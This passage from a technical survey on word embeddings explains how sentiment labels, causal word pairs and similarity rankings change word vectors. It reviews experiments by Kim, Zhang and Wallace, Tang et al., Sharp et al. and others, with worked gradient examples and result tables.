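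A positive coefficient means that, with the other score held constant, models with a higher score did better. By these figures, greater similarity among a theme's words goes with worse sorting of documents. Xiao and colleagues suggest that similar words, such as "coffee" and "beer", can come from entirely different scenes and so make the theme less clear. Unlike Levy and Goldberg, they did not vary the contexts of one method, and the 17 models they compared differ in many other ways. They also picked tasks that they expected to favour one property or the other. The result supports the idea that similarity and association can be competing goals, but it does not show how much a change of context would help an ordinary classifier.

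These experiments qualify the claim that words with the same contexts get nearly the same vector, because whether two words have the same contexts depends on what the researcher counts as context. Florida shares its contexts with Tampa when the context is a window of five, and with Texas when it is grammatical relations. If a vector lacks something a task needs, the choice of contexts may be the reason, and other contexts may supply it without labelled examples. The results on analogies and on different parts of speech show that this choice involves a trade-off, so it helps to know the task before training the vectors.

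Grammatical contexts are less likely to separate "good" from "bad". Both words modify the same nouns, as in "good movie" and "bad movie", and people join them in phrases such as "good or bad". Vulić and colleagues' search selected these two relations for adjectives. Levy and Goldberg's grammatical vectors group words that have similar roles in sentences, as opposites usually do. Hill and colleagues found that people agreed more closely on adjectives than on nouns or verbs, and thought that models might need specific ways of capturing opposites and sentiment to match people's judgments.

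## "Good" and "bad" in sentiment classification

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text is favourable or unfavourable. "Good" and "bad" have similar contexts under every definition of context tried so far, but review labels distinguish them because "good" occurs more often in favourable reviews and "bad" in unfavourable ones. Between 2013 and 2019, several groups measured how much training on such labels changes word vectors and how much this improves accuracy. The vectors change a great deal, but the gain in accuracy is often small because classifiers can already extract a good deal of sentiment information from vectors trained without labels.

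### What one labelled sentence does

A very simple classifier averages the vectors of the n words in a sentence and takes the dot product of the average with a list of weights u:

p = σ(u · (v_1 + … + v_n)/n)

Here p is the estimated probability that the sentence is favourable, and the label y is 1 for favourable sentences and 0 for unfavourable ones. Training reduces the loss

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

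which is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. Write z for the number inside σ. The derivative of L with respect to z is p − y, and the derivative of z with respect to any one word vector is u/n. Multiplying the two gives the gradient for each word:

∂L/∂v_i = (p − y) u / n

The program multiplies this by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the vector. In a favourable sentence p − y is negative, so every word's vector moves in the direction of u, and in an unfavourable sentence it moves the opposite way.

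The rule has the same form as the Skip-gram update, with u in place of the context vector. But the context vector of "movie" moves "good" and "bad" in the same direction, while the labels move them in opposite directions along u.

Suppose there are two one-word sentences, "good", labelled favourable, and "bad", labelled unfavourable. Their vectors are (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), u stays fixed at (0, 1), and the learning rate is 1.

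1. The dot products with u are 0.1 and 0, so p is 0.525 for "good" and 0.5 for "bad".
2. The errors p − y are −0.475 and 0.5.
3. "Good" moves to about (1, 0.575) and "bad" to (1, −0.5).
4. The cosine between them falls from 0.995 to about 0.55. A second step of the same kind would take it to about 0.10.

The first number in each vector stays at 1 because u is zero there. Fine-tuning of this kind preserves what the model learned from the contexts, except along the directions that the classifier uses.

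In a real sentence of 20 words, each word receives a twentieth of the correction, so "the" and "movie" receive as much as "good". Over thousands of sentences, the corrections to "the" roughly cancel because it occurs in both praise and complaints, while most of the corrections to "good" add up. Training normally adjusts u at the same time. Larger networks have more layers between the words and the answer, but the error still reaches the word vectors through the weights in those layers.

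### Random, frozen and fine-tuned vectors

The best-known test of this is Kim's *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). Kim put a small convolutional network on top of the 300-dimensional CBOW vectors that Mikolov's team had trained on 100 billion words of Google News.

1. It lays the vectors of the words in a sentence end to end.
2. A filter, which is a list of weights w, covers h neighbouring words at a time and computes c_i = f(w · x_i + b). Here x_i holds the vectors of the h words starting at word i, b is a constant, and f replaces negative values with zero.
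3. The filter slides along the whole sentence, and the network keeps only the largest c_i. Each filter thus reports how strongly its favourite pattern occurs anywhere in the sentence.
4. There are 100 filters for each of three widths (three, four and five words), which makes 300 numbers per sentence. A final layer turns these into a probability for each label.

Kim trained the network in three main conditions: with the CBOW vectors frozen, with the CBOW vectors fine-tuned, and with word vectors that started as random numbers and were trained on the labels alone. For each dataset, Kim used the same random starting values for the network in every condition. The table gives accuracy in per cent on all seven datasets.

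| Dataset | What the labels distinguish | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | favourable and unfavourable film reviews | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
| SST-1 | five grades, from very negative to very positive | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| SST-2 | the same film reviews, positive or negative only | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Subj | subjective and objective sentences | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| TREC | six types of question | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
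| CR | favourable and unfavourable product reviews | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| MPQA | positive and negative opinion phrases | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

Frozen vectors beat randomly initialized ones on every dataset, and by more than three points on five of the seven. The randomly initialized vectors learned only from the sentiment labels, so they could learn that "good" and "bad" are opposites. The frozen vectors could not learn this from the labels, yet they scored 4.9 points higher on film reviews. Kim had expected a gain but was surprised by its size.

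Fine-tuning added much less. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on the five-grade reviews (SST-1) and by 0.4 to 0.8 points on four other datasets, and it fell slightly on product reviews and opinion phrases. The gain on SST-1 was about 55 of the 2,210 test sentences, while the 0.4-point gain on SST-2 was about seven of 1,821. Five-grade classification may benefit more because it depends on finer distinctions, such as the one between "good" and "great". Kim also trained on labeled phrases from within the sentences, which made both SST training sets about ten times larger. These phrases cannot fully explain the gain on SST-1, because SST-2 had them too and gained little.

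Kim also tried a network with two copies of the CBOW vectors, one frozen and one fine-tuned, hoping the frozen copy would keep the network from drifting too far from the original vectors. This version did best on SST-2 (88.1%) and product reviews (85.0%) but did worse than plain fine-tuning on the other five datasets.

### Repeated runs

Confirming a difference of half a point requires repeating the experiment, because a network trained twice on the same data gives slightly different results. Zhang and Wallace (2015), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran Kim's network many times on the same datasets. They divided each dataset into ten parts, tested on each part after training on the other nine, and averaged the ten scores. Even these averages varied by up to 1.5 points from run to run, although only the random numbers used in training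 changed.

Zhang and Wallace averaged over ten such runs, which gives more reliable results. With 100 filters per width, as in Kim's network, fine-tuning added between 0.3 and 0.9 points on six datasets. Product reviews were among the six, so Kim's loss there was probably due to chance. The loss on MPQA was not due to chance, since fine-tuned vectors scored 89.2% there against 89.6% for frozen ones, and also did worse in the seven other sizes of network that Zhang and Wallace tried, although they describe fine-tuning as better throughout. On the five-grade reviews, fine-tuning added 0.9 points (46.2% to 47.1%), compared with 2.5 in Kim's results. Unlike Kim, they trained on whole sentences only, so the smaller gain may be due partly to having fewer labels.

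A smaller replication points the same way, with one reversal. Mandelbaum and Shalev (2016), in *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks*, rebuilt the network with a different training algorithm and ran it on five of Kim's datasets:

| Dataset | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 76.4 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| SST-1 | 41.0 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| SST-2 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
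| Subj | 91.1 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| TREC | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.6 |

The frozen vectors scored higher than the fine-tuned ones on the five-grade reviews, where Kim had found the largest benefit from fine-tuning. The comparison is not quite even, because on four of these datasets the frozen version was trained for 25 passes through the data and the fine-tuned version for only four. The TREC scores also look odd, at five points above Kim's and seven above Zhang and Wallace's. A change of training algorithm seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

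Mandelbaum and Shalev added a case in which frozen vectors clearly did worse. The task was to identify which of ten people had written a tweet, and almost half of the vocabulary, including hashtags and emoticons, had no Google News vector. These words received random vectors, and freezing kept them random. Accuracy was 83.8% with frozen vectors, 89.2% with fine-tuned vectors, and 89.1% with vectors that all started random and were learned from the labels. Here, training on the labels made up for the missing pretrained vectors, which is a different problem from pretrained vectors that lie too close together.

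### The new neighbours of "good", "bad" and "n't"

Both copies of the word vectors in the two-copy network started out identical, so comparing them shows how training on the labels changed the vectors. After training the network on SST-2, Kim listed the four words with the highest cosine similarity to several target words in each copy.

| Word | Frozen copy | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
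| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |

Before fine-tuning, "good" was the nearest neighbour of "bad". Fine-tuning removed each word from the other's list of neighbours. The closest word to "good" changed from "great" to "nice", which is arguably nearer to it in strength. SST-2 has only two labels, so they don't mark "great" as stronger praise than "good". The network may have learned the difference from how consistently each word occurs in favourable phrases.

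The most striking change is to "n't", the piece left over when software splits "don't" into "do" and "n't". Its old neighbours look close to random, apart from "ca" and "wo", which seem to be the first halves of "can't" and "won't". Its new neighbours are all negation words. Negation matters a great deal for sentiment, so it makes sense that training on the labels grouped them. The exclamation mark, which had no CBOW vector and started from random numbers, ended up near "lush", "beautiful" and "terrific".

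However, only one of the four words in each frozen list had the wrong sentiment. The other three neighbours of "bad" were negative, and the other three neighbours of "good" were positive.

### How a classifier finds sentiment in frozen vectors

A classifier can separate "good" from "bad" without changing their vectors if it puts large weights on the few numbers where they differ. If training changes only u, the invented vectors above stay at (1, 0.1) for "good" and (1, 0) for "bad", and their cosine stays at 0.995. With u = (−1, 20), the dot products are 1 and −1, so the classifier gives "good" a probability of 0.73 and "bad" 0.27.

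However, a weight of 20 magnifies every difference in the second number, including those unrelated to sentiment. A neutral word at (1, 0.15) would get a dot product of 2 and a probability of 0.88, higher than that of "good". Fine-tuning avoids this by enlarging the difference between the vectors for "good" and "bad", so the classifier can use smaller weights. How much it helps depends on how small that difference was originally.

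In real embeddings, the difference between the vectors of two opposites is often substantial. Mandelbaum and Shalev quote a cosine of 0.71 between the word2vec vectors of "long" and "short". If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c, the difference between them has a length of √(2 − 2c), which is 0.76 in this case, or about three quarters of the length of each word vector. A classifier can therefore still distinguish words whose vectors have a high cosine, provided that the difference lies along a direction that helps predict the labels.

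Zhang and Wallace also tested almost exactly the classifier from the beginning of this section, averaging frozen word2vec vectors and training only the weights. It classified 81.3% of the SST-2 sentences correctly. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on word counts, with a separate weight for each word. Such a model cannot confuse "good" with "bad" on account of their similarity, because it has no notion of similarity. It scored 81.1%. On the other film-review dataset, MR, the word counts were slightly ahead, with 78.2% to 77.7%. If the closeness of opposites did serious damage, the word counts should have won by a wide margin. (Similar vectors also have an advantage that could hide some damage, since a classifier that has learned about "terrific" can apply it to a rarer word with a similar vector.)

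In another experiment, they gave the convolutional network filters only one word wide, so it processed each word separately and could not learn from phrases such as "not bad". Fine-tuning lowered this network's accuracy on six of the seven datasets, including from 79.2% to 77.9% on MR and from 83.2% to 82.6% on SST-2, even though such a network would be expected to depend most on having "good" and "bad" well apart. With filters three words wide or more, fine-tuning raised accuracy on both MR and SST-2. Fine-tuning may therefore help more by capturing how words combine, as the new neighbours of "n't" suggest, than by separating individual opposites.

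Layers above the vectors can do more than a single set of weights. Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015) found in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* that a simple deep network that ignores word order could compete with much slower models on sentiment, and sometimes beat them.

A whole sentence offers many clues to sentiment, so accuracy on sentences doesn't show how well the vectors of individual words record it. In *Enriching Word Embeddings with a Regressor Instead of Labeled Corpora*, Abdalla, Sahlgren and Hirst (2019) trained a linear classifier to tell positive from negative words by their CBOW vectors. They used three published lists of sentiment words, with equal numbers of positive and negative words. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 74%, compared with 50% for guessing, depending on the list and on whether the vectors came from tweets or Wikipedia.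 Vectors trained on ordinary contexts thus record some sentiment but far from all of it, at least when they have only 50 dimensions, as these did.

These results narrow the case against unaltered vectors. The closeness of "good" and "bad" is a problem for anyone who uses cosines directly, for instance to suggest synonyms, but it matters much less for a trained classifier, because much of the learning from labels happens in the layers above the vectors.

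### Putting sentiment into the vectors first

Other researchers changed the vectors before training any task model. This makes sense when the final classifier is simple or when several systems will share the same vectors.

Labutov and Lipson (2013), in *Re-embedding Words*, start from finished vectors and a set of labelled reviews. They point out that the right similarity depends on the task. "Dramatic" and "pleasant" may both speak for a film, but in a dating profile they point in opposite directions. In their method each word on its own tries to predict the label of the review it occurs in, and a penalty keeps its vector near the old one. The loss is

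L = −Σ log p(y | w) + λ Σ |v_w − v_w⁰|²

where p(y | w) comes from σ(u · v_w), the first sum runs over every word of every review, and v_w⁰ is the word's original vector. The first part gives the same gradient as before, with n equal to 1. The second part pulls the vector back, more strongly for larger λ. Adapting 16,000 words to 20,000 reviews and training the classifier took about five seconds.

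The test used film reviews from IMDB and vectors from methods older than word2vec. Adapting the best of these vectors with 20,000 labelled reviews raised accuracy from 73.4% to 81.2%. Most of the improvement did not depend on the original vectors. When Labutov and Lipson replaced them with zeros, so that all the information came from the labels, accuracy still reached 80.2%. When the classifier was also given the words each review contained, it scored 86.2% with either the original or the adapted vectors. This suggests that the classifier could learn equally well from the words directly what the vectors had gained from the labels.

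Tang, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Sentiment-Specific Word Embedding for Twitter Sentiment Classification*, trained new vectors on contexts and sentiment together. To get enough labels they collected 10 million tweets, half with happy emoticons and half with sad ones, and treated the emoticon as the label. Their network takes a short sequence of words t from a tweet and a corrupted copy t′, in which a random word replaces the middle one. It gives each sequence a context score f and a sentiment score g, and the loss is

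L = α · max(0, 1 − f(t) + f(t′)) + (1 − α) · max(0, 1 − δ g(t) + δ g(t′))

where δ is 1 for happy tweets and −1 for sad ones. The first part falls to zero once the real sequence has a context score at least 1 higher than the corrupted copy. This is the prediction of context in another form. The second part asks for a higher sentiment score than the copy in happy tweets and a lower one in sad tweets. The number α sets the balance between them, and values of 0.5 to 0.6 worked best.

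The researchers then froze the vectors and trained a linear classifier on about 3,600 tweets that people had labelled as positive or negative. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Vectors | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 73.2 |
| Skip-gram, adapted by the method of Labutov and Lipson | 75.2 |
| Context part of the loss only | 74.9 |
| Sentiment only | 81.3 |
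| Context and sentiment together | 83.7 |

Most of the 10.5-point gain over Skip-gram comes from the sentiment labels, and training on contexts as well adds 2.4 points over labels alone. Tang and colleagues also checked the 100 nearest neighbours of each word in a list of sentiment words. With Skip-gram, 66% of the neighbours had the same polarity as the word, compared with 77% for their best vectors, which were trained with the joint loss.

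The emoticons were poor labels on their own. A classifier trained directly on the 10 million tweets scored 64 at best, about 20 points below the one that used the tweets to train word vectors. Sad faces sometimes appear in cheerful tweets and happy faces in sarcastic ones, and these labeling errors probably do less harm when the labels are used to adjust word vectors than when they are used to train the classifier itself.

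Abdalla and colleagues rebuilt a later version of this joint loss, compared it with CBOW, and found about half the benefit. Macro-F1 on positive and negative tweets rose from 69.2 with CBOW to 74.6 with the joint loss. When they added neutral tweets as a third class, it fell from 54.2 to 52.8. The emoticon labels contain no neutral class, so training pushes every word towards positive or negative. Removing one of the network's non-linear steps raised the three-class score to 55.3 but lowered the two-class score slightly, to 73.3.

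Abdalla and colleagues also found a way to do without labelled texts. Psychologists have asked people to rate about 14,000 English words from unpleasant to pleasant. The researchers trained a linear model to predict these ratings from ordinary CBOW vectors and used it to estimate a rating for every word in the vocabulary. They then trained new vectors to predict both contexts and estimated ratings. With text from Wikipedia, macro-F1 on the two classes of tweets rose from 69.2 to 73.2. For words that nobody had rated, the estimates came entirely from the old vectors, so the new training made existing information about those words more prominent and did not need to add any.

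Yu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Refining Word Embeddings for Sentiment Analysis*, also used word ratings, but to correct vectors that were already trained. They reordered each word's nearest neighbours by how similar their ratings were to that word's rating. They then moved the word's vector towards those of its neighbours, most strongly towards the highest-ranked ones, using a loss that also penalizes distance from the vector's original position.

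A simpler method is to treat the label as part of the context. In *A Simple and Effective Approach for Fine Tuning Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, Al-Khatib and El-Beltagy (2019) started from the Google News vectors and continued CBOW training on labelled text. They included a vector for the label, such as "positive", in the average that CBOW uses to predict the middle word, and left the loss otherwise unchanged. With the resulting vectors, a network that reads sentences word by word scored 49.3% on the five-grade film reviews, up from 46.6% with the original vectors, and 87.7% on the two-class version, up from 86.3%. On Arabic tweets, the method raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.1% for eight emotions, but it did not help on a task in which one tweet could express several emotions.

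These gains range from just over one point to more than ten, although every method addresses the same problem of opposites having similar vectors. The starting vectors probably explain part of the difference. Tang and colleagues used 50 numbers per word and 10 million tweets, while the Google News vectors have 300 numbers per word and were trained on 100 billion words, so they were more likely to capture weak patterns such as sentiment. The classifier and its training data also matter. A linear model trained on 3,600 labelled tweets has few examples from which to learn a weak pattern, while Kim's network had many times more on SST-2. The emoticons also gave the joint loss millions of labels that Skip-gram did not use, so the ten-point gain reflects both the extra labels and the choice to build them into the vectors.

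## Word vectors for questions about causes

Answering a question about causes depends on how two words are related and in which direction. "Infection" and "sweating" are both related to "fever", but infection causes fever and sweating results from it. Sharp, Surdeanu and colleagues (2016), in *Creating Causal Embeddings for Question Answering with Minimal Supervision*, tried to encode this information in word vectors by changing the word pairs that Skip-gram trains on. They did not change its training method or use labelled questions to train the vectors.

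Many question-answering systems of the time ranked candidate answers by how closely their words were related to the words of the question. Sharp and colleagues argue that the answer should have the specific relation the question asks for, so the answer to "What causes fever?" should contain a cause of fever. Ordinary word vectors measure relatedness of any kind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "fever" has a cosine of 0.7 with "sweating", because both words occur with "patient", "night" and "symptoms", and a cosine of 0.6 with "infection". A system that ranks by cosine then puts "sweating" ahead of "infection", the actual cause. It also puts "sweating" first for "What does fever cause?", where that answer is correct. The system cannot give the two questions different answers because cos(a, b) always equals cos(b, a).

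### Separate vectors for causes and effects

With an ordinary window, Skip-gram's separate word and context vectors do little to distinguish cause from effect, because "infection" is a neighbour of "fever" whenever "fever" is a neighbour of "infection". Sharp and colleagues used the version of Skip-gram that Levy and Goldberg had adapted for grammatical relations, and made the effect the context of the cause. A word's word vector therefore represents its effects, and its context vector represents its causes.

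The PMI formula still describes the ideal dot products, but the counts now come from cause-effect pairs. The table uses invented counts from a list of 1,000 pairs to show how this separates the two directions.

| Cause → effect | Pairs found | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| infection → fever | 40 | 4 | 2.30 |
| fever → infection | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |
| sweating → fever | 1 | 1.6 | −0.47 |
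| fever → sweating | 30 | 2 | 2.71 |

Sharp and colleagues still compare vectors by cosine, but they take the cause's vector from one set and the effect's vector from the other. Swapping the two words therefore uses two different vectors and gives a different score. For "What causes fever?", "infection" now scores far above "sweating", and for "What does fever cause?" the order reverses.

Ordinary vectors may contain some information about causal direction even though their cosines can't express it. Rojas-Carulla, Baroni and Lopez-Paz (2017), in *Causal Discovery Using Proxy Variables*, tested whether a program could tell which word in a pair such as "virus" and "death" names the cause. They used 1,970 pairs on which at least 18 of 20 annotators had agreed. The best simple rule, which picked the word that usually comes first in a sentence, reached 59% accuracy. Classifiers trained on labelled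 pairs, with co-occurrence statistics or ordinary word vectors as input, reached up to 85%. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues suspect that these classifiers partly exploited biases in the dataset. For example, a classifier could do well by learning that "virus" is usually a cause, whatever the other word is.

They preferred a method that gives the classifier less opportunity to do this. For each of 10,000 frequent words, it takes the dot products of that word's context vector with the vectors of the two words in the pair. The two dot products are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and a classifier learns to recognise the direction of causation from the shape of the cloud of 10,000 points. The classifier was right for 75% of the test pairs.

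### Thirteen patterns and 815,233 pairs

To collect training pairs, Sharp and colleagues wrote 13 rules for phrases that clearly signal causation, such as "X led to Y".

1. A parser analyses the grammar of each sentence. Most of the text came from Gigaword, a large news collection, and the rest from Simple English Wikipedia.
2. Four other rules mark possible causes and effects, which may be noun phrases or whole clauses. In "The collapse of the housing bubble caused stock prices to fall", the cause is the whole phrase about the collapse and the effect is the clause about prices.
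3. The 13 causal rules look for a trigger such as "led" and check that a marked cause and a marked effect are attached to it.
4. The program keeps only nouns, verbs and adjectives and pairs every word of the cause with every word of the effect, so the example yields bubble → fall and housing → price, among others.

This produced 815,233 pairs of phrases and over 3.6 million pairs of words, from which Skip-gram learned vectors of 200 numbers. Skip-gram still predicts contexts, but the 13 rules determine what counts as a context. The supervision comes entirely from this choice of pairs, whereas for sentiment it came from an extra loss term or labelled texts.

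Sharp and colleagues checked about 250 of the phrase pairs and found some noise in 44% of them. One noisy pair came from a sentence about a television show that relies on confrontational topics, which lead to fistfights. The rules took the whole description of the show as the cause, so Skip-gram also trained on the word pairs show → fistfight and rely → fistfight.

They tried two remedies. The first trains a second set of vectors with causes as the contexts of effects and averages the scores from both sets, which helps with rare words. The second gives less weight to phrase pairs that are less likely to be causal. It scores each pair t by

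S(t) = log [p(t | causal) / p(t)] · log freq(t)

and divides the pairs into five groups by score, with lower weights for lower groups. The first factor is a PMI, which measures how strongly the pair is tied to causal patterns. The second corrects PMI's tendency to favour rare pairs.

Sharp and colleagues also trained two other kinds of model on the same phrase pairs. One uses a method from machine translation to estimate the probability of an effect word given a cause word. The other is a convolutional network that turns the cause phrase and the effect phrase into separate vectors and compares them. Unlike the other models, it can use short word sequences.

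### Ranking causal pairs

The direct test used 1,730 pairs of nouns from SemEval-2010 Task 8, a public dataset of relations between nouns. Half of the pairs were a cause and its effect, such as "dancing" and "happiness". The other half had some other relation, such as "juice" and "grapefruit", where the juice comes from the grapefruit. A good model ranks the causal pairs above the others. Since most of the other pairs are also related, knowing how related two words are does little to help a model pick out the causal pairs.

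Sharp and colleagues published their results as curves. Xie and Mu (2019), in *Boosting Causal Embeddings via Potential Verb-Mediated Causal Patterns*, give the areas under the precision–recall curves:

| Vectors | Area |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Skip-gram, window of five | 0.52 |
| Causal | 0.62 |
| Causal, trained in both directions | 0.64 |
| Causal, both directions, weighted against noise | 0.64 |

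A random order would score about 0.50, so ordinary vectors are barely better than chance. The causal vectors are better but far from perfect. A table of the extracted pairs was very precise for the pairs it contained but covered only 35% of the causal test pairs, whereas the vectors can score any pair whose two words both occurred somewhere in the training data.

### Answering questions

The second test used 3,031 causal questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where users answered each other's questions and voted for the best answer. Each question had at least four candidate answers. A search component scored the candidates, and a supervised ranker then reordered them using that score and several cosines between the words of the question and the answer. With causal vectors, the program checked whether the question asked for a cause or an effect and chose the vectors accordingly. The table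 shows how often the voted best answer came first. Every row after the first includes the search score.

| Information given to the ranker | Best answer first |
|---|---|
| Random order | 16.4% |
| Search score only | 24.3% |
| Translation model | 23.5% |
| Convolutional network | 24.7% |
| Table of extracted pairs | 29.6% |
| Causal vectors | 31.3% |
| Ordinary vectors | 34.6% |
| Ordinary and noise-weighted causal vectors | 35.5% |
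| Ordinary and causal vectors | 37.1% |
| Ordinary vectors and both kinds of causal vectors | 37.3% |

Causal vectors alone did worse than ordinary ones, even on causal questions. Combining the two kinds worked better than using either alone, and all three combinations in the table significantly outperformed ordinary vectors (p < 0.05). The largest gain was 2.7 points, or about 80 questions. The ranker gave the most weight to overall similarity measured with ordinary vectors. This makes sense because an answer has to be about the right subject before it can name the right cause, and vectors trained only on causal pairs contain much less information about subjects.

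Scores on the direct test predicted scores on the questions poorly. The translation model had ranked noun pairs about as well as the causal vectors, but on the questions it did slightly worse than the search score alone. Weighting against noise had improved the top of the noun ranking, but when the causal vectors were combined with ordinary vectors, it lowered the score on questions from 37.1% to 35.5%. Sharp and colleagues suggest that the supposed noise included ordinary associations that help answer questions.

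The system also worked better than its score on the question test suggests. Sharp and colleagues examined 20 questions it was marked as getting wrong and judged its answer at least as good as the one voted best for 70% of them. Some errors came from the causal vectors. For a question about growing up with an older sibling who is better at everything, a high score for grow → better helped an irrelevant answer rank first.

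### Predicting the words between two nouns

Hashimoto, Stenetorp and colleagues (2015), in *Task-Oriented Learning of Word Embeddings for Semantic Relation Classification*, found a way to choose the prediction target without writing causal patterns. In "conflicts are caused by players", the words between the two nouns reveal the relation. They therefore trained vectors to predict each word between two nouns from the nouns themselves, the words next to the missing one, and averages of the words before and after the whole expression. The model estimates the probability of a word w as

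p(w | f) = σ(u_w · f + b_w)

where f lays all these vectors end to end, u_w is a list of weights for w, and b_w is a constant. Because the two nouns have separate places in f, their order matters. CBOW would average them and lose it. Training used negative sampling on 1.4 billion noun pairs from Wikipedia, over a thousand times the number of phrase pairs that Sharp and colleagues extracted.

The task was the full version of SemEval-2010 Task 8, with 8,000 labelled training sentences and 2,717 test sentences. It has nine relations, each in two directions, and a class for everything else. "Stress is a cause of divorce" and "the burst was caused by pressure" belong to different classes because the cause comes first in one and second in the other. The classifier updated the word vectors as it learned from the labels. Its F1 score was 78.2% when training started from random vectors, 81.8% from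 CBOW vectors and 82.8% from the new vectors.

The last difference is only one point, though Hashimoto and colleagues call it significant, and the confidence interval they report for a version with extra features is almost three points wide. The labelled sentences usually state the relation, which makes the task easier for any set of vectors. In cross-validation on the training sentences, the two nouns alone gave an F1 of 61.8%, while the words between them gave 70.2%. A question-answering system often has no such words, because the effect may be in the question and the cause in the answer.

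The new noun vectors still captured ordinary similarity. Their correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 was 0.690, compared with 0.687 for CBOW. Hashimoto and colleagues trained on every noun pair with no more than ten words between them, so their data still covered all kinds of relation. Sharp and colleagues, who kept only causal pairs, had to add a second set of vectors to recover ordinary similarity.

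### Which words carry the cause

Pairing every word of a cause with every word of its effect produces many false pairs even when the rules extract the right phrases. Xie and Mu (2019), in *Distributed Representation of Words in Cause and Effect Spaces*, assume only that at least one pair of words carries the causal relation. Their Max-Matching method scores a cause phrase C and an effect phrase E by their best pair:

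score(C, E) = max v_c · v_e, over all words c in C and e in E

Here v_c is the cause vector of c, and v_e is the effect vector of e. For a real phrase pair, training raises only the score of this best word pair. For a randomly combined phrase pair, it lowers the scores of all the word pairs. In the sentence about fistfights, the method could learn from confrontational → fistfight and ignore show → fistfight.

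With the same 815,233 phrase pairs, Max-Matching raised the area in the noun-ranking test from 0.64 to 0.80. Xie and Mu also trained vectors on Chinese phrase pairs and tested whether the vectors could find the word pair that two annotators had marked as causal. Max-Matching found it in 58.6% of 355 phrase pairs, compared with 24.9% for a version that treated all word pairs as causal and 12.7% for ordinary vectors. Treating non-causal word pairs as causal probably explains most of the difference between the two causal versions, although they also used different loss functions.

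On the Yahoo! questions, however, adding all their causal vectors to the ordinary ones gave 37.9%, only 0.6 points above Sharp and colleagues' best result. Much cleaner training pairs therefore improved the noun ranking a lot but the answers very little.

Max-Matching did not solve the shortage of data either, since about 30% of the noun pairs in the test contained a word for which the causal vectors had no training examples. In *Boosting Causal Embeddings via Potential Verb-Mediated Causal Patterns*, the same researchers used reliable causal word pairs to find more verbs that signal causation. They first removed pairs of identical words and pairs that appeared in both directions, since nothing should cause itself and two things should not cause each other. The program then learned a weight for each verb from how often the verb connected the remaining pairs, and "spark", "precipitate" and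 "exacerbate" received the highest weights. Adding phrase pairs linked by such verbs to the training data, with lower weights for weaker verbs, extended the vectors to almost all the test pairs and raised the area to 0.87.

### Causal pairs in newer models

Language models trained on far more text have not removed the trade-off between quantity and noise. Li, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CausalBERT*, gave extra training on causal pairs to models such as RoBERTa, which learns by filling in missing words. With 558,000 word pairs from narrow patterns such as "virus-caused infection", a small RoBERTa model classified 82.6% of the 1,730 noun pairs correctly. Adding about two million noisier pairs reduced this to 67.0%. PMI from ordinary co-occurrence reached 52.9%, close to guessing. (The scores for RoBERTa are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues monitored the test pairs during training.)

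On the Yahoo! questions, a large RoBERTa model scored 39.5% without the causal pairs and 37.8% with them. BERT, a related model, scored 38.5% alone and 40.1%, the best result, when the causal knowledge was stored in added parameters so that it did not overwrite what BERT had already learned.

Retrieval systems that compare whole passages by their vectors have the same difficulty with causes. In *Causal Retrieval via Semantic Regularization*, Shin, Choi and Hwang (2025) gave one such system the question "Why are clouds flat at the bottom?" and it returned a passage saying that cloud bottoms sometimes aren't flat. Their system, Cawai, returned a passage explaining that clouds begin at the height where air can no longer hold all its water as vapour.

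Cawai uses one network for causes and another for effects. Training moves the vector of a cause towards that of its effect, while a second part of the loss keeps it close to the vector that a frozen copy of the original model gives the same text. In one test, the systems had to find the effect of a given cause among two million sentences, mostly unrelated ones from Wikipedia. Cawai ranked the right sentence first in 20.4% of cases, compared with 16.0% for an ordinary retriever trained on the same cause-effect pairs. Without the second part of the loss, Cawai's figure fell to 11.5%. Again, causal training worked well only when the system's vectors also continued to represent what a text is about. Cawai often did worse than ordinary retrievers on general questions, but averaging the two systems' scores gave results at least as good as the better of the two in nearly every comparison.

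## Correcting word vectors with similarity rankings and dictionaries

Using cause-effect pairs changed which contexts the vectors were trained to predict, but the goal was still prediction. In *Supervised Fine Tuning for Word Embedding with Integrated Knowledge*, Yang and Mao (2015) trained for similarity instead, adjusting finished vectors to put each word's nearest neighbours in a better order. Retrofitting and counter-fitting, two methods from the same period, also correct finished vectors, using dictionaries of synonyms and, for counter-fitting, antonyms. None of these methods needs labelled examples from a downstream task.

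### Context prediction as an indirect goal

Yang and Mao argue that word vectors should agree with people's judgements of which words are similar. Skip-gram and related methods are instead trained to predict contexts, and they produce similar vectors for similar words only because the two goals usually coincide. These methods also require a definition of context. Yang and Mao think no definition is best in general, because each emphasises some information and loses other information, so every embedding has a bias.

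To illustrate this, they trained the same model with three window sizes and looked up the nearest neighbours of "snake". The closest word was "tarantula" with a window of five and "cobra" with a window of seven or nine, and "python" made the top five only with a window of seven. These differences are small and irregular, and some may be due to chance. Levy and Goldberg provide better evidence for the same point, because switching to grammatical relations changed Florida's neighbours from Tampa to Texas.

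### Merging the rankings of several embeddings

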